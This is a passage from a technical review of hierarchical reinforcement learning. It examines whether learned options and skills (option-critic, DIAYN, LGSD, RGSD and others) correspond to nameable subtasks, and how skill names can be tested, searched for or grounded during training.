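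Harb and colleagues claim that the cost makes options more interpretable, and support this with coloured trajectories from one game, Amidar, in which the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies. Without the cost, the agent stopped its option at every step, but with it the agent kept one option for long stretches and stopped mostly at intersections, where it had to choose a direction. The pictures are easy to follow, but they did not test whether people could predict what an option would do next. The cost also has to suit the game. In Hero, another Atari game, the agent scored 2,625 without a cost, 20,100 with one setting and 0 with another. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) proposes learning a separate cost for each state and option instead of using one fixed number.

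Harutyunyan and colleagues' termination critic (2019) instead trains the stopping rules on a separate objective and uses the task reward only for the policies. Chunduru and Precup (2022), in *Attention Option-Critic*, describe that objective as predictability and credit it with preventing collapse and making options more useful for planning. Predictable stopping should probably also make an option easier to name if a person can recognise the place where it reliably ends, though a planning algorithm can use end points that no person would recognise.

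A switching cost controls how long options last, but not what they do. An agent can avoid the cost entirely by running a single option forever, which is the other form of collapse. *Disentangling Options with Hellinger Distance Regularizer* (Hyun, Choi and Kwak, 2019) reports results for option-critic trained with four options and a switching cost of 0.01. In the runs whose option usage they tabulated, the agent spent 100% of its time in one option in Seaquest, on a simulated cheetah and on a one-legged hopper. In Hero it mainly used two options, but they had nearly the same action probabilities in the states that Hyun and colleagues examined.

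Their remedy rewards options for choosing different actions in the same state. They measure the difference between two options' action probabilities P and Q with the Hellinger distance:

H(P, Q) = √(1 − Σ √(P(a) × Q(a)))

The distance is 0 when two options have identical action probabilities and 1 when they never choose the same action. If one option presses "up" 90% of the time and "down" 10%, and the other does the reverse, the distance is √(1 − 0.6) = 0.63. Training adds the average distance over all pairs of options to the objective.

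The remedy raised the average distance in Seaquest from 0.29 to 0.93, close to the maximum, yet the agent still spent all its time in one option and its score hardly changed, at 1,724 against 1,688. The results were more encouraging on a simulated swimmer, where different options came to earn different amounts of the reward for moving forward. Hyun and colleagues hoped that people could eventually steer an agent by choosing options, as a football coach switches between attacking and defensive tactics, but they concluded that they had not managed to interpret what their options meant. A large distance between two options shows only that they differ, and a discriminator shows no more than that about two skills.

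Chunduru and Precup tried to make options differ in what they observe. Their example is a person leaving the house, who looks at the coat while putting it on and at the door while opening it. Each option has a mask, a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply the parts of the observation, so the option receives some parts at full strength and others hardly at all. Training rewards masks that differ between options and change little from one step to the next.

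The four-room maze suits this idea because the agent's observation has one entry for each cell, so a person can view each mask as a map. In an example with four options, ordinary option-critic used one option 88% of the time and another 12%, and never used the other two. With masks, the shares were 20%, 34%, 8% and 38%, and each option worked mostly in its own part of the maze. The masks were still an imperfect guide to where the options ran. Chunduru and Precup report a probability of 0.17 that an option runs where its mask is almost zero.

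In their comparison, ordinary option-critic's options kept changing after the agent had learned the task, so a name that was right at one point in training could be wrong 100,000 frames later. The masked options stayed in their own regions even after Chunduru and Precup moved the goal, so a person could fairly call one of them "the option for the upper-left room". That name describes where the option runs, but the direction it takes there depends on the current goal. In Seaquest, the masks cover abstract features inside the network, so interpreting them is guesswork. One option appears to attend to the fish and divers in the middle of the screen, and the other to the oxygen bar and the edges.

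### The 2026 study of the four-room maze

Despite these problems, one option-critic result seemed to support the idea of subtasks. Agents with more options reach the goal faster. Liu and Jing (2026) point out in *When Do Options Help?* that adding options gives the agent more behaviours that can last for several steps, more separate policies to train, and more choices for the meta-controller. Any of these could improve the score.

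In September 2026 they reported experiments that separate the three. They used the original four-room maze, a 13 × 13 grid with 104 free cells and the goal in the east doorway, and kept the algorithm's original settings. They trained agents with one, two, four and eight options for 1,000 episodes, with 350 random seeds for each, under five sets of movement rules. Four of these sets sometimes send the agent somewhere it did not choose. After training, they froze each agent, switched off random moves and calculated the expected number of steps to the goal, up to a limit of 1,000.

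The main control forces every option to stop after one step, so the meta-controller picks an option again in each cell. The table shows the average number of steps to the goal when the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step. In the last column, options also stop after one step, but the agent made a random move 10% of the time during training.

| Options | Learned stopping | Forced to stop at every step | Forced to stop, with random moves in training |
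|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 | 36.5 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 | 45.2 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 | 55.1 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 | 85.0 |

Going from one option to eight made the agent about eight times faster, whether or not options could last more than one step. The differences between the first two columns of results are within the noise at every option count. A one-step option cannot be a stretch of behaviour such as "leave this room", so the gain from adding options does not depend on the agent learning such behaviour.

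Learned stopping did affect the number of steps the agent took during the last 100 episodes of training with the original reward. It helped by 12% to 24% with two options, made little difference with four, and slowed the agent by 11% to 37% with eight. Liu and Jing explain the reversal with a small example. Option G gives a reward of 1 three times out of four, and option B always gives ½. Each option has two actions, and the agent tries each action once. With probability 1/16, both tries of G give no reward, so the agent estimates G's value as 0 and B's as ½. The meta-controller may later propose G again, but the stopping rule compares the two estimates and continues with B. The agent therefore never corrects its estimate of G and loses an average of ¼ per step, whereas an agent that always stops would try G again. With more options, the stopping rule can block useful experiments more often.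 It can also block useless ones, so learned stopping can either help or hurt.

Liu and Jing then looked at what the extra options contribute. Each option's policy turns numerical preferences into probabilities in a way that exaggerates small differences. With the original settings, a single update shifts the balance between moves by 250 times the advantage. If the four moves start out equally likely, an advantage of 0.008 raises a move's probability to about 0.71, and an advantage of 0.032 raises it to about 0.999. The agent then almost never tries the other moves in that cell, and further updates to the favoured move are close to zero, so the option keeps whichever move looked good first. Liu and Jing call this policy necrosis.

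They count an option as stuck in a cell if its most likely move there does not shorten the walk to the goal. Under the movement rules with the most frequent random jumps, a typical option was stuck in about 59% of cells, whether there was one option or eight. The next table divides the cells by whether any option works there and, if so, whether the meta-controller picks one that does. The last column covers the remaining cells.

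| Options | Every option is stuck | One works, but the meta-controller picks a stuck one | The meta-controller picks one that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| 2 | 36.5% | 17.6% | 45.9% |
| 4 | 15.5% | 32.9% | 51.6% |
| 8 | 3.9% | 42.7% | 53.4% |

Extra options reduced the chance that all options fail in the same cell, but did not make any individual option better. As that chance fell, the average number of steps to the goal fell from 959.5 to 220.5. If eight options got stuck independently, all eight would be stuck in 0.594⁸ = 1.5% of cells. The measured figure was 3.9%, so their failures overlap somewhat.

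Each option in the eight-option agent is a faulty attempt at the whole route, not a subtask. All eight learned from the same reward for the same goal, and on average each points the wrong way in more than half the maze. Their combined score rises in the same way as it would if each had mastered part of the route, so a better score with more options is not evidence that any of them is a subtask.

If the extra options only make up for stuck cells, fixing those cells should make the extra options unnecessary. Liu and Jing trained agents for 500 episodes, made an exact copy of each, and let one copy make random moves 10% of the time for the remaining 500 episodes. They tested both copies without random moves. With the original reward, random moves during training cut the average for agents with a single option from 306.7 steps to 55.4, and all 350 agents improved. With eight options, training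 with random moves gave a slightly worse average, 60.4 steps against 56.4. The last column of the first table shows the same pattern more strongly, with one option working best once the agent explores and each further option adding steps. Neural-network agents in a continuous version of the maze also needed only one option once they explored properly.

These results come from small mazes with a single floor plan and from one algorithm with its original settings. The stuck cells are partly due to those extreme settings, though a single option also failed in a neural version with much milder ones. The evidence on how learned stopping affected the neural agents was inconclusive. The test for stuck cells also requires knowing the correct moves, which is easy in a maze but rarely possible elsewhere. Real subtasks should be most valuable when they are reused, but Liu and Jing kept the goal in one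 place, whereas Bacon and colleagues had emphasised recovery after the goal moved. The theory covers stopping rules trained only on the task reward. It does not cover switching costs or predictable stopping, which change the objective, and Liu and Jing leave open whether either can be shown to help.

The paper says that under the most extreme rules, the agent jumps to a uniformly random free cell on half of its steps. Such an agent would land on the goal by chance about once every 208 steps, even if its other moves never got it anywhere, yet the average for one option is 959.5 steps. The jumps presumably work differently from the description. Comparisons between agents that ran under the same rules may be unaffected, but the absolute numbers deserve some caution.

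### Options defined by a subgoal

A designer can match an option to a subtask by giving it a reward of its own that makes its purpose clear, as with the robot's grasping option. In the four-room maze, an option could earn a reward of 1 for entering the east doorway and stop there. A person could then measure its failures by counting the starting cells from which it never reaches the doorway. An option learned by option-critic has no goal of its own, so it can't be tested this way.

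Doorways are natural subgoals because they are bottlenecks, states that many routes have to pass through. Some algorithms find bottlenecks automatically, so the designer doesn't have to list them. The resulting option still has a definition, "reach this state", although in a game the state may be a screen that has no name. Subgoals can also be combined with option-critic, since its updates work equally well if an option learns from a subgoal reward instead of the task reward, as Bacon and colleagues point out.

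This clarity has drawbacks. A person or an algorithm has to pick the subgoals, and there are about 4.6 million ways to choose four cells out of 104. Bacon and colleagues give this combinatorial character as the reason such methods are hard to scale. The policies also take a lot of training, and in the worst case reaching one subgoal is as hard as solving the whole task. An option that learns only from its own reward also ignores the rest of the problem, so it will take the quickest way to the doorway even if that crosses cells that carry a penalty in the full task.

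A fixed set of subgoals may also rule out the best behaviour. If an agent's options all lead to doorways, it can reach a goal in the middle of a room only by taking single steps. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a ready-made skill for opening doors, which could fail on a door that sticks and needs an unusual push and jiggle. They add that a badly chosen decomposition can slow learning.

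Chunduru and Precup saw this kind of slowdown when they set the masks by hand, limiting each of four options to one room. These options had the clearest labels in their study, but the agent learned more slowly than with learned masks or plain option-critic. They suggest this was probably because the agent had only one option available in each room, so every option had to be good before the agent could do well. Giving each room two options helped, but learning was still significantly slower than with either alternative.

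## How can a skill be named after it has been learned?

The hand-set masks in the four-room maze gave each option a clear label, but the agent learned more slowly. A designer can avoid this slowdown by letting the agent learn without labels and naming the skills afterwards. To name them, someone can either run a code and describe what happens, or start from a description, such as a demonstration or a reward, and search for the code that fits it.

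### Watching rollouts

The simplest method is to watch rollouts of one code and describe them in a phrase of ordinary words, as Eysenbach and colleagues did for DIAYN's skills. The phrase can only describe the rollouts the observer saw, and there may be very few. For the pole on a cart, Eysenbach and colleagues plotted one rollout for each code. A single rollout can't show whether the same code would still balance a pole that started at a steeper tilt.

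The length of the rollout also affects which name fits a skill. In another experiment by Eysenbach and colleagues, the agent starts in a hallway that leads to a large room. DIAYN's skills all leave through the hallway and separate only in the room, because the reward they collect there makes up for being indistinguishable at first. Someone who watched only the hallway would give every skill the same name. They also label four of the ant's skills as moving right, left, up and down, although the ant never learned to walk in a straight line. "Moves right" may be a fair name for a short piece of an arc, but it stops being true once the ant has turned.

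### Searching with a demonstration

DIAYN's discriminator works in the other direction, from a demonstration to the code most likely to have produced its states. This succeeded for three of the cheetah's demonstrations but not for a handstand. The skill then gets the name a person gave the demonstration, so a library of named recordings could label a whole set of skills.

The procedure multiplies the discriminator's probabilities over all the demonstrated states, so one badly matched state can rule out a code. Suppose a demonstration has three states, and the discriminator gives code 4 probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.01 and code 9 a probability of 0.3 each time. The products are 0.0036 and 0.027, so code 9 wins, although code 4 matched two of the three states better. Multiplying therefore favours skills that visit every state in the demonstration, which Eysenbach and colleagues count as an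 advantage. The product also ignores order. If the state listed only positions and no velocities, the procedure would return the same code for a recording of a drawer opening and for that recording played backwards.

The 600 numerical tests used demonstrations from DIAYN agents trained with a different random seed, and agents with 50 skills matched these better than agents with five did. But every demonstration was a behaviour that DIAYN tends to produce, so the tests give little evidence of how well the agents would match demonstrations from people, who might well choose other behaviours, such as a handstand.

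### Searching with a reward

A reward can also name a skill, since a task like "bring the gripper to this point" is easy to write as a formula. Eysenbach and colleagues ran every skill and scored it on running, jumping and distance from the starting point. Running every skill is practical with 50 codes but not with continuous codes, of which there are infinitely many.

Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel (2022), in *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching*, search for a matching skill without running the agent. A trained discriminator defines a reward for each skill's code, which is high for steps typical of that code. The method looks for the code whose discriminator reward is most similar to a reward written by a person. Mutual information does not determine which of many possible rewards a skill corresponds to, and in this method a person supplies the candidate.

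Two rewards can contain very different numbers and still call for the same behaviour. Adeniji and colleagues therefore compare them with a distance called EPIC, short for equivalent-policy invariant comparison. It first removes the parts of each reward that make no difference to which policy is best, and then computes

D = √((1 − ρ) ÷ 2)

where ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of steps. The distance is 0 if the rewards rise and fall together, about 0.71 if they are unrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites. For example, suppose the discriminator reward for code 7 is 0, 1 or 2 when a cart reaches the left, middle or right of a track. A task reward of 5, 10 or 15 for the same three places has a distance of 0 from it, and a task reward of 15, 10 or 5 has a distance of 1. Simple subtraction would treat both task rewards as poor matches. When Adeniji and colleagues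 tried matching by absolute or squared differences, the chosen skills earned 8.7 and 7.9, compared with 21.0 for EPIC.

They tested the method on simulated robot arms that had learned continuous codes without a task. The table shows the average reward that the chosen skill earned before any training on the task.

| Task | Code chosen by reward matching | Best of 10 random codes after trying each | One random code |
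|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 95.9 | 85.0 | 16.7 |
| Push a block to a goal | 80.2 | 74.3 | 51.5 |
| Move a kettle | 105 | 105 | 18.7 |
| Slide a cabinet open | 5.00 | 4.81 | 2.00 |
| Open a hinged cabinet | 175 | 175 | 7.02 |
| Turn on a light | 182 | 190 | 53.7 |

Reward matching did about as well as trying ten codes on the robot, and far better than random codes on most tasks. These results are averages over only three seeds, and the results for random codes varied widely.

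In a simple task that involved moving a point around a plane, the skills with the smallest distance reached the goal precisely, and those with the largest distance went the opposite way. Adeniji and colleagues also plotted the distance for several goals over every code in a two-dimensional code space. Each goal had its own smooth band of good codes. Researchers could use a plot like this to give whole regions of the code space labels such as "towards the top left", which suits continuous codes better than a list of separate names.

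The method needs a reward written as a formula and a sample of plausible states, which Adeniji and colleagues drew evenly from the rough bounds of the robot's workspace. It doesn't use the behaviour itself, only the discriminator reward, which describes what the skill was trained to do, so the match is misleading if the policy never learned to do it. Like the search with a demonstration, it always returns some code, even if the best match is poor.

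### Sorting behaviour with vision-language models

A vision-language model trains on pictures and text that describes them. It turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for pictures with similar meanings. *EXTRACT* (Zhang, Heo and colleagues, 2024) uses these embeddings to assign every moment in a set of recordings of a robot arm to a numbered cluster, with each cluster representing a type of behaviour.

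Their first attempt grouped the embeddings directly and gave skills that were specific to one layout or one type of object. The solution was to subtract the embedding of the first picture in each recording:

e_t = embedding of picture t − embedding of picture 1

Each difference represents the change since the start, so picking up a cup on the left should look similar to picking up a cup on the right. The K-means algorithm then divides the differences into K groups, and a filter smooths out very short changes of group. Zhang and colleagues used eight groups for a simulated kitchen, and one group contained clips of the arm opening a cabinet.

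People chose the words "opening a cabinet" after looking at the clips. They also chose the number of groups, picking eight because it gave the most visually pleasing result in the kitchen. The robot's performance on new tasks would not have singled out eight, since it was about the same with three, five or eight groups and fell only with 15. Another clustering algorithm, which doesn't need the number of groups in advance, gave very poor groups under some settings.

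Subtracting the first picture may also cause some groups to represent a stage in the sequence instead of a type of movement. If the arm moves a kettle and then opens a cabinet, the difference at the end includes both changes, whereas if it opens the cabinet at the start of a recording, the difference includes only that change.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a network that produces arm movements from a group number and five other numbers, which adjust how the arm carries out the behaviour. They compare this to calling a function with arguments. A person might reasonably call the function "open the cabinet", but the five arguments have no names. The group numbers shaped the skills during training, but the same sorting could also be applied to videos of an agent that has already learned its skills.

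A captioning model, which takes a video and returns a sentence, could replace the person who looks at the clips. The early trouble with layouts could recur with captions, because a fluent sentence about a kitchen could describe the objects in view but get the movement wrong.

### Describing when a code runs

A name for a behaviour doesn't explain why the agent chose it. In *SkillTree*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) replace the usual neural meta-controller with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a choice of skill code. They learn a fixed list of codes from recordings, 16 for a simulated kitchen, and then train a tree to choose among them. They then simplify the tree so that each question compares a single measurement, such as the position of the arm or of an object, with a threshold.

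In the kitchen task, the robot has to open a microwave, move a kettle, turn on a burner and switch on a light. A tree with three levels of questions and at most eight end points completed an average of 3.03 of the four subtasks, and a neural meta-controller with continuous codes completed 3.08. When Wen and colleagues instead trained a tree to imitate that neural agent, it grew to 987 end points and completed only 2.11 subtasks. The skills made the small tree possible because it only had to choose which behaviour to run, rather than every movement of the arm.

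This method takes a record of states and chosen codes and produces a condition, such as "run code 5 while the microwave is closed". The measurements in the condition have names because a programmer named them, but code 5 is still only a number. To find out what each code does, Wen and colleagues held it fixed and measured how often the robot completed each of the four named subtasks. A single code could complete several subtasks with different rates of success, so the codes did not each match one subtask. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the network that carries out each code remains unexplained.

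They conclude from the tree's small size that it is easy to understand. That is plausible for the choice between codes, but a short tree with badly named codes could make someone confident but wrong about what the robot is about to do.

### A test for a name

One way to test a skill's name is to measure how well it predicts rollouts that nobody has watched yet. Suppose someone watches a robot arm run code 7 from 20 starting positions similar to those in training. The arm pushes a block to the left in 19 of them, so they name the code "push the block left". They then define success exactly, for example as the block finishing at least five centimetres to the left of where it began. A second person, who doesn't know which code is running, scores 100 rollouts from new starting positions, chosen to cover the range of situations in which the robot will work.

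Code 7 fits its name in 61 of the 100 new rollouts, so the true rate is probably between 51% and 71%. If the true rate from familiar starts were also 61%, 19 successes out of 20 would be very unlikely. The name is therefore more accurate from familiar starts, and watching more rollouts from those starts would never have revealed the problem.

The second person also scores every other code from the same 100 starts. Code 12 pushes the block left in 40 of them, and no code besides 7 and 12 does. Code 7 produced 61 of the 101 rollouts that fit the name. If both codes run equally often, someone who sees the block move left and guesses code 7 will be right about 60% of the time.

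Both figures are needed because a name can score well on one and badly on the other. If an agent has 50 codes and 100 rollouts from each, "moves the arm" might fit all 5,000 rollouts, but only 100 of them, or 2%, come from code 7. A very detailed name, such as "pushes the block seven centimetres left and then lifts the gripper", might fit no rollouts from other codes, but only three of the 100 from code 7.

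Dividing the results by starting position can show how to improve a name. Here are the same invented rollouts, divided by where the gripper started:

| Gripper's starting position | Starts | Code 7 pushes left | Code 12 pushes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the right of the block | 60 | 57 | 12 |
| Anywhere else | 40 | 4 | 28 |
| All | 100 | 61 | 40 |

"Push the block left if the gripper starts on its right" is correct in 57 of 60 cases (95%), and 57 of the 69 rollouts that fit it (83%) come from code 7. The better name does not cover the other 40 starts. It also needs to be tested on new rollouts, because somebody who tries enough conditions on the same 100 will eventually find one that fits by luck.

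The main experiments in these four papers don't test names this way. Adeniji and colleagues report the reward that a chosen code earned, and Zhang and colleagues report how well a robot learned new tasks. The discriminator scores in DIAYN predict how closely a skill will match a demonstration, which checks the search for a skill, not its name. The success rates in SkillTree come closest. They show how often a code completes each subtask and how often the other codes do, and the test needs both. It also requires writing down a name in advance and scoring it from starting positions that weren't used to choose it. These results don't show how often a person or a captioning model would name a discovered skill correctly.

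### New starts, new seeds and further training

The invented name failed because the code produced different behavior from new starting positions. A skill network learns how to respond to a code only in the states it visits during training. DIAYN's reward also doesn't require the same movement from every start, so a skill might walk to its usual states from one position and crawl there from another.

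In EXTRACT, the accuracy of a name depends on the starting state in a different way. Zhang and colleagues did not give the state of the scene to the network that produces the arm movements, so that it would transfer better to new tasks. The same code with the same five arguments therefore specifies the same movements wherever the arm is. "Open the cabinet" is accurate if the gripper starts near the handle, but otherwise the arm makes an opening movement in empty air. The policy that chooses the code has to make sure the arm starts in the right place. In SkillTree the network receives the state, which may be why a single code can complete several subtasks. Both designs give good reason to expect a name's accuracy to depend on the starting state, but neither paper measures how often a particular name fails from a new starting state.

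Changing the training seed has a larger effect, because it can give every behaviour a new number. DIAYN's comparison of five seeds didn't check individual codes, but each of the 600 tests with demonstrations took a skill from one seed and searched for the closest skill in another. When the discriminator's score was high, the two skills behaved similarly, so at least some behaviours recur under new numbers. The tests don't measure what share of a repertoire recurs.

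The search may also let names carry over between seeds. A person can search a new agent's codes using a recording of the hop or a reward formula for it, whereas a list entry such as "code 7 = hop" is useless for a new agent. A person still has to check each match, since the new agent may have no hopping skill.

Further training can change what a skill does without changing its number. Adeniji and colleagues choose a code by reward matching and then keep training the policy on the task. All the codes share one network, so improving one can alter the others, and the reward on the current task wouldn't show it. In SkillTree, the network that moves the arm stays fixed while the robot learns a new task, but the vectors that represent the codes keep changing, so code 5 can produce a new behaviour. A table of success rates from before this stage could describe outdated versions of the codes.

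EXTRACT separates the definition of a skill from its execution. For the hardest tasks, Zhang and colleagues use the original groups to label new demonstrations and retrain the network that produces the movements. Retraining doesn't change the definition of group 4, but it can change the movements that the robot makes for code 4. Zhang and colleagues freeze the network before reinforcement learning starts, so the movements for each code stay the same from then on.

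The clearest evidence of drift comes from the option-critic agents in the four-room maze, whose options kept changing after the agent had learned the task. None of the other papers measures how quickly a name goes out of date. For a DIAYN agent, a saved copy of the original discriminator could provide a warning with little extra computation. If the probability it assigns to code 7 while the agent runs that skill falls from 0.9 to 0.4 after the agent is retrained, the behaviour has probably changed and the name should be tested again. A steady 0.9 is less conclusive, because the skill might now visit the same places in a different order.

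## Can skills be given meaning while they are being learned?

A name given to a skill after training can stop fitting, because nothing in the training objective ties the skill's code to that name. A designer can instead build some of the meaning into the objective, so that the agent learns kinds of behaviour that a person has already described. Researchers have tried this with outside knowledge ranging from a choice of which state variables matter to tens of thousands of recordings paired with sentences.

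### Choosing what the discriminator observes

The simplest method is to change the discriminator's input. Eysenbach and colleagues gave DIAYN's discriminator only f(s), a function of the state that a person picks, and left the reward otherwise unchanged. The simulated ant's state has 111 numbers, and f(s) kept only the position of its centre of mass. If two codes take the ant to the same place with different leg movements, the discriminator can't tell them apart, so the agent gains only from going to different places. A person therefore knows before training that each code will be named after a place or a route.

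The choice of features doesn't determine which code sends the ant to which destination, or whether it walks, hops or rolls there. It also doesn't require the destinations to be far apart.

Eysenbach and colleagues tested these skills on the task where a meta-controller steers the ant to five waypoints in a fixed order. The meta-controller did better with them than with skills learned from the full state. They described the choice of features as a way of incorporating supervision and called the improvement unsurprising. The method takes almost no extra work when the state already lists the right quantity, but somebody has to know which quantity that is, and a camera image doesn't list the centre of mass.

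### Measuring distance between descriptions

A fixed list of features can't express a preference that changes as the agent makes progress. A robot arm, for example, first has to reach an object, and after that a person mainly cares where the object goes. Rho, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Guided Skill Discovery*, handle this with a large language model. Their method, LGSD, computes a distance between two states in four steps:

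1. A hand-written program, the annotator, turns the numbers in each state into text, such as a list of the coordinates of the robot's hand and the object.
2. A language model (GPT-4 Turbo) receives this text along with a prompt written by a person, and returns a short description.
3. A second model turns each description into an embedding.
4. The distance d is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, so identical descriptions are at distance 0.

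The agent then earns the same reward as in LSD, (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z, except that φ may not move further than d between one state and the next. (Cosine distances can break the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, so Rho and colleagues apply the limit only to successive states and prove that this produces a proper distance between all states.)

The prompt narrows the search by having the model describe some states identically. To keep the ant in the northern half of a plane, the prompt defines a y-coordinate below 0 as southern. The model has to give x and y for a northern position, and one fixed sentence for any southern position. Because all southern states have the same description, φ can't change while the ant moves around in the south, and the ant gets no reward there. For the arm, the model has to give the distance between hand and object until the object has moved,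 and the object's position from then on.

To test LGSD, Rho and colleagues wrote one prompt for each compass direction and sampled 150 skill codes from each trained ant. The ants stayed in the intended half of the plane. The robot arm pushed its object into the intended half but did not cover all of it. In a harder test, the arm started as far from the object as possible. Over 200 random skills, LGSD moved the object half a metre on average, five times as far as the best of the other methods (DIAYN, DADS, LSD, CSD and METRA).

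The language model probably contributed little of the meaning in these experiments. The annotator had already labelled the coordinates, and the prompt contained the threshold, the two cases and the wording of the answer. The model only had to compare a number with zero and fill in a template, or at most work out a distance, which a few lines of code could do. The fivefold advantage combines the value of the language with the value of a hint that the object mattered, because the other methods received all 16 numbers of the arm's state without that hint. A baseline that received only the object's position would have helped to separate the two, but the study did not include one.

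The language model contributes more when a category is hard to program. In one demonstration with four objects on the table, the arm learned to handle only the edible ones, a banana and a can of meat. The annotator presumably supplied the objects' names, but the knowledge that bananas are food came from the language model. This example comes from a single training run and has no score.

LGSD also makes it easier to look up a code. During training, another network learns to predict the code from a description of the state it led to. A person can then type "The object is located at [0.3, 0.2]" and get a code, without specifying where the arm should end up. Rho and colleagues showed this for six positions. The main drawback is the number of calls to the language model, which they reduced by rounding states to a coarse grid and reusing earlier answers.

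### One phrase for the whole repertoire

Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, use outside models more sparingly. Their method, FoG, multiplies METRA's reward by a score f that depends on the state the agent reaches:

r = f(s′) × (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

If the state is a list of numbers, ChatGPT or Claude writes a small program for f once, before training. If the state is an image, the vision-language model CLIP compares it with two phrases, such as "agent stands normally" and "agent flips over", and f is 1 when the first phrase fits better and 0 otherwise. When trained from images, METRA's cheetah flipped in over 70% of episodes. FoG's cheetah flipped less than the cheetah of any other method that learned to travel.

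Yang and colleagues also asked for postures that are hard to write as a formula. They trained a humanoid to be "twisted", and ten people who watched videos picked FoG's agent as more twisted 90% of the time. For a running posture, 70% picked FoG's agent. The second result is weak evidence, because if ten people chose between two agents at random, seven or more would pick FoG's about 17% of the time.

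FoG uses one phrase to describe all the skills. Every code produces a twisted humanoid, but the phrase doesn't mention the direction it travels, which differs between codes, so someone would still have to run each code to find out. The score is also computed from one state at a time, so it works poorly for behaviours defined by a sequence, such as crouching and then jumping. When the input is an image, the phrase has to refer to something visible, so to keep the cheetah on the left of its track, Yang and colleagues had to describe the colour of the ground.

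### Codes tied to recorded movements

A recording of a person moving specifies far more than a phrase does. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (Rho, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings to train a humanoid whose actions have 69 numbers, compared with the walker's six. On this humanoid, DIAYN's skills were not recognisable as behaviours, and METRA's skills moved the arms, legs, torso and head independently and at random. Rho and colleagues' explanation is that the number of possible movements grows exponentially with the number of joints, while the share that a person would recognise stays small. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, METRA did learn to travel in different directions on a humanoid whose actions had 21 numbers, though the two set-ups also differed in other ways.

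The new method, RGSD, reverses DIAYN's order of work. It trains its version of the discriminator before the agent has moved at all, on 20 motion-capture clips of walking, running, sidestepping, moving backwards and punching. The clips already have names, since their files are called things like "side step left" and "Walk turn right 90". A network μ turns each state into an arrow of length one with 16 numbers. Training lowers

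loss = −log [ e^(a·b/T) ÷ (e^(a·b/T) + Σ e^(a·c/T)) ]

where a and b are the arrows for two moments in the same clip, each c is the arrow for a moment in a different clip, and T is a constant. The loss falls when a and b point the same way and the c arrows point elsewhere. After training, the arrows within a clip were almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99998 to the clip's mean arrow. That mean arrow becomes the clip's code, z_m.

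With this network in place, DIAYN's reward turns into a reward for imitation:

r = constant + κ × μ(s) · z_m

where κ is a fixed positive number. The product μ(s) · z_m is 1 when the agent's state looks like part of the clip, and one half when its arrow is 60 degrees off. Every moment of the clip earns the same top reward, so the reward by itself doesn't make the agent go through the movement in order. RGSD therefore also ends the episode if the body strays too far from the recording. The agent imitates a clip in 70% of episodes. In the other 30% it receives a random code and practises under DIAYN's usual rules, starting from a pose taken from one of the clips.

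Rho and colleagues compared RGSD with three methods that learn skills by imitation, after removing some of the engineering from two of them to isolate the main algorithms. RGSD kept the body parts closer to the recording than Meta-Motivo, the strongest of the three, in four of the five types of movement. Meta-Motivo's movements looked more natural by a statistical measure, also in four of the five.

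A harder test of a skill's name is whether it still fits the behaviour in a new situation. Rho and colleagues trained a meta-controller to reach goals in a 20-by-20-metre arena while moving in a commanded style, with a bonus for choosing codes close to that style's clip. When the command was to move backwards and the goal lay in front, RGSD's humanoid made a large detour to keep moving backwards, while Meta-Motivo's walked forwards and that of another method, CALM, ran forwards. The backward clips contain no turns, so RGSD's agent had to learn backward turning for itself, and the name "backwards" still fit what it did.

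The evidence for discovery is weaker in another example. Rho and colleagues say that the agent learned to sidestep in many directions although their recordings contain only one sidestep, to the right. But their list of clips also includes a sidestep to the left.

Names also become less reliable for codes farther from the clips' codes. To look for new skills, Rho and colleagues sampled codes near each clip's code, typically about 30 degrees away in their 16-dimensional space. A code drawn at random from all directions, as in the discovery episodes, is typically about 60 degrees from the nearest of the 20 clips' codes. Their main evaluation of new skills doesn't cover codes that far away. The position of such a code doesn't suggest a name either, because the loss pushes all the clips' codes apart regardless of what the clips show. At the loss's ideal solution, the code for a 45-degree left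 turn would be about as far from the code for a 90-degree left turn as from the code for an uppercut.

### Why METRA could not use the recordings

Rho and colleagues tried building such a method on METRA, which looks like a better foundation than DIAYN because mutual information can be high for skills that barely differ, but they ran into a problem with repetitive movements. METRA's reward over a whole rollout, like LSD's, depends only on how far φ has moved from start to finish. The humanoid's state describes its body relative to itself, so after one full stride a walker is back in almost the same state. φ therefore ends almost where it began, and even a perfect walk earns almost no reward.

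Adding the humanoid's position in the room to the state would separate the two ends of the stride. But position, unlike joint angles, can grow without limit, so the agent could earn the most reward by travelling in different directions, no matter how it moved its body. Movements that stay in one place, such as shaking hands, would still earn no reward.

Adding a clock causes a different problem. Each clip becomes a straight line in φ, with the state at step t lying t units from the origin. If the agent follows one clip for 100 steps and then switches to another whose line is at right angles to the first, its position in φ would have to jump by √(100² + 101²), or about 142 units, in one step. METRA allows at most 1. In the experiments, such jumps made training highly unstable. DIAYN avoids this problem because it rewards each state separately, so a pose can earn the same reward each time it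 recurs.

### Sorting clips into categories

RGSD needs recordings of a body like the agent's, which may not exist for an ant or a cheetah, but people can still recognise what such a body is doing. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026), a person labels 25-step clips of the agent's own behaviour while it trains. The person assigns each clip to a category, such as running or jumping, or marks it as irrelevant, and a network learns to predict these choices.

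Their method, SRSD, then reserves part of the code for the category. In the robot experiments, a code has 32 numbers. The first 28 are random, and the last four are a switch with one position for each of four categories, for example (0, 1, 0, 0) for the second. The agent's reward is

r = exploration reward + diversity reward + w × log p(c | s, a)

where p(c | s, a) is the probability that the network gives to the category c named in the code, and the weight w rises from 0 as the labels come in. A person who reads the switch knows what kind of behaviour to expect, though not which variant of it.

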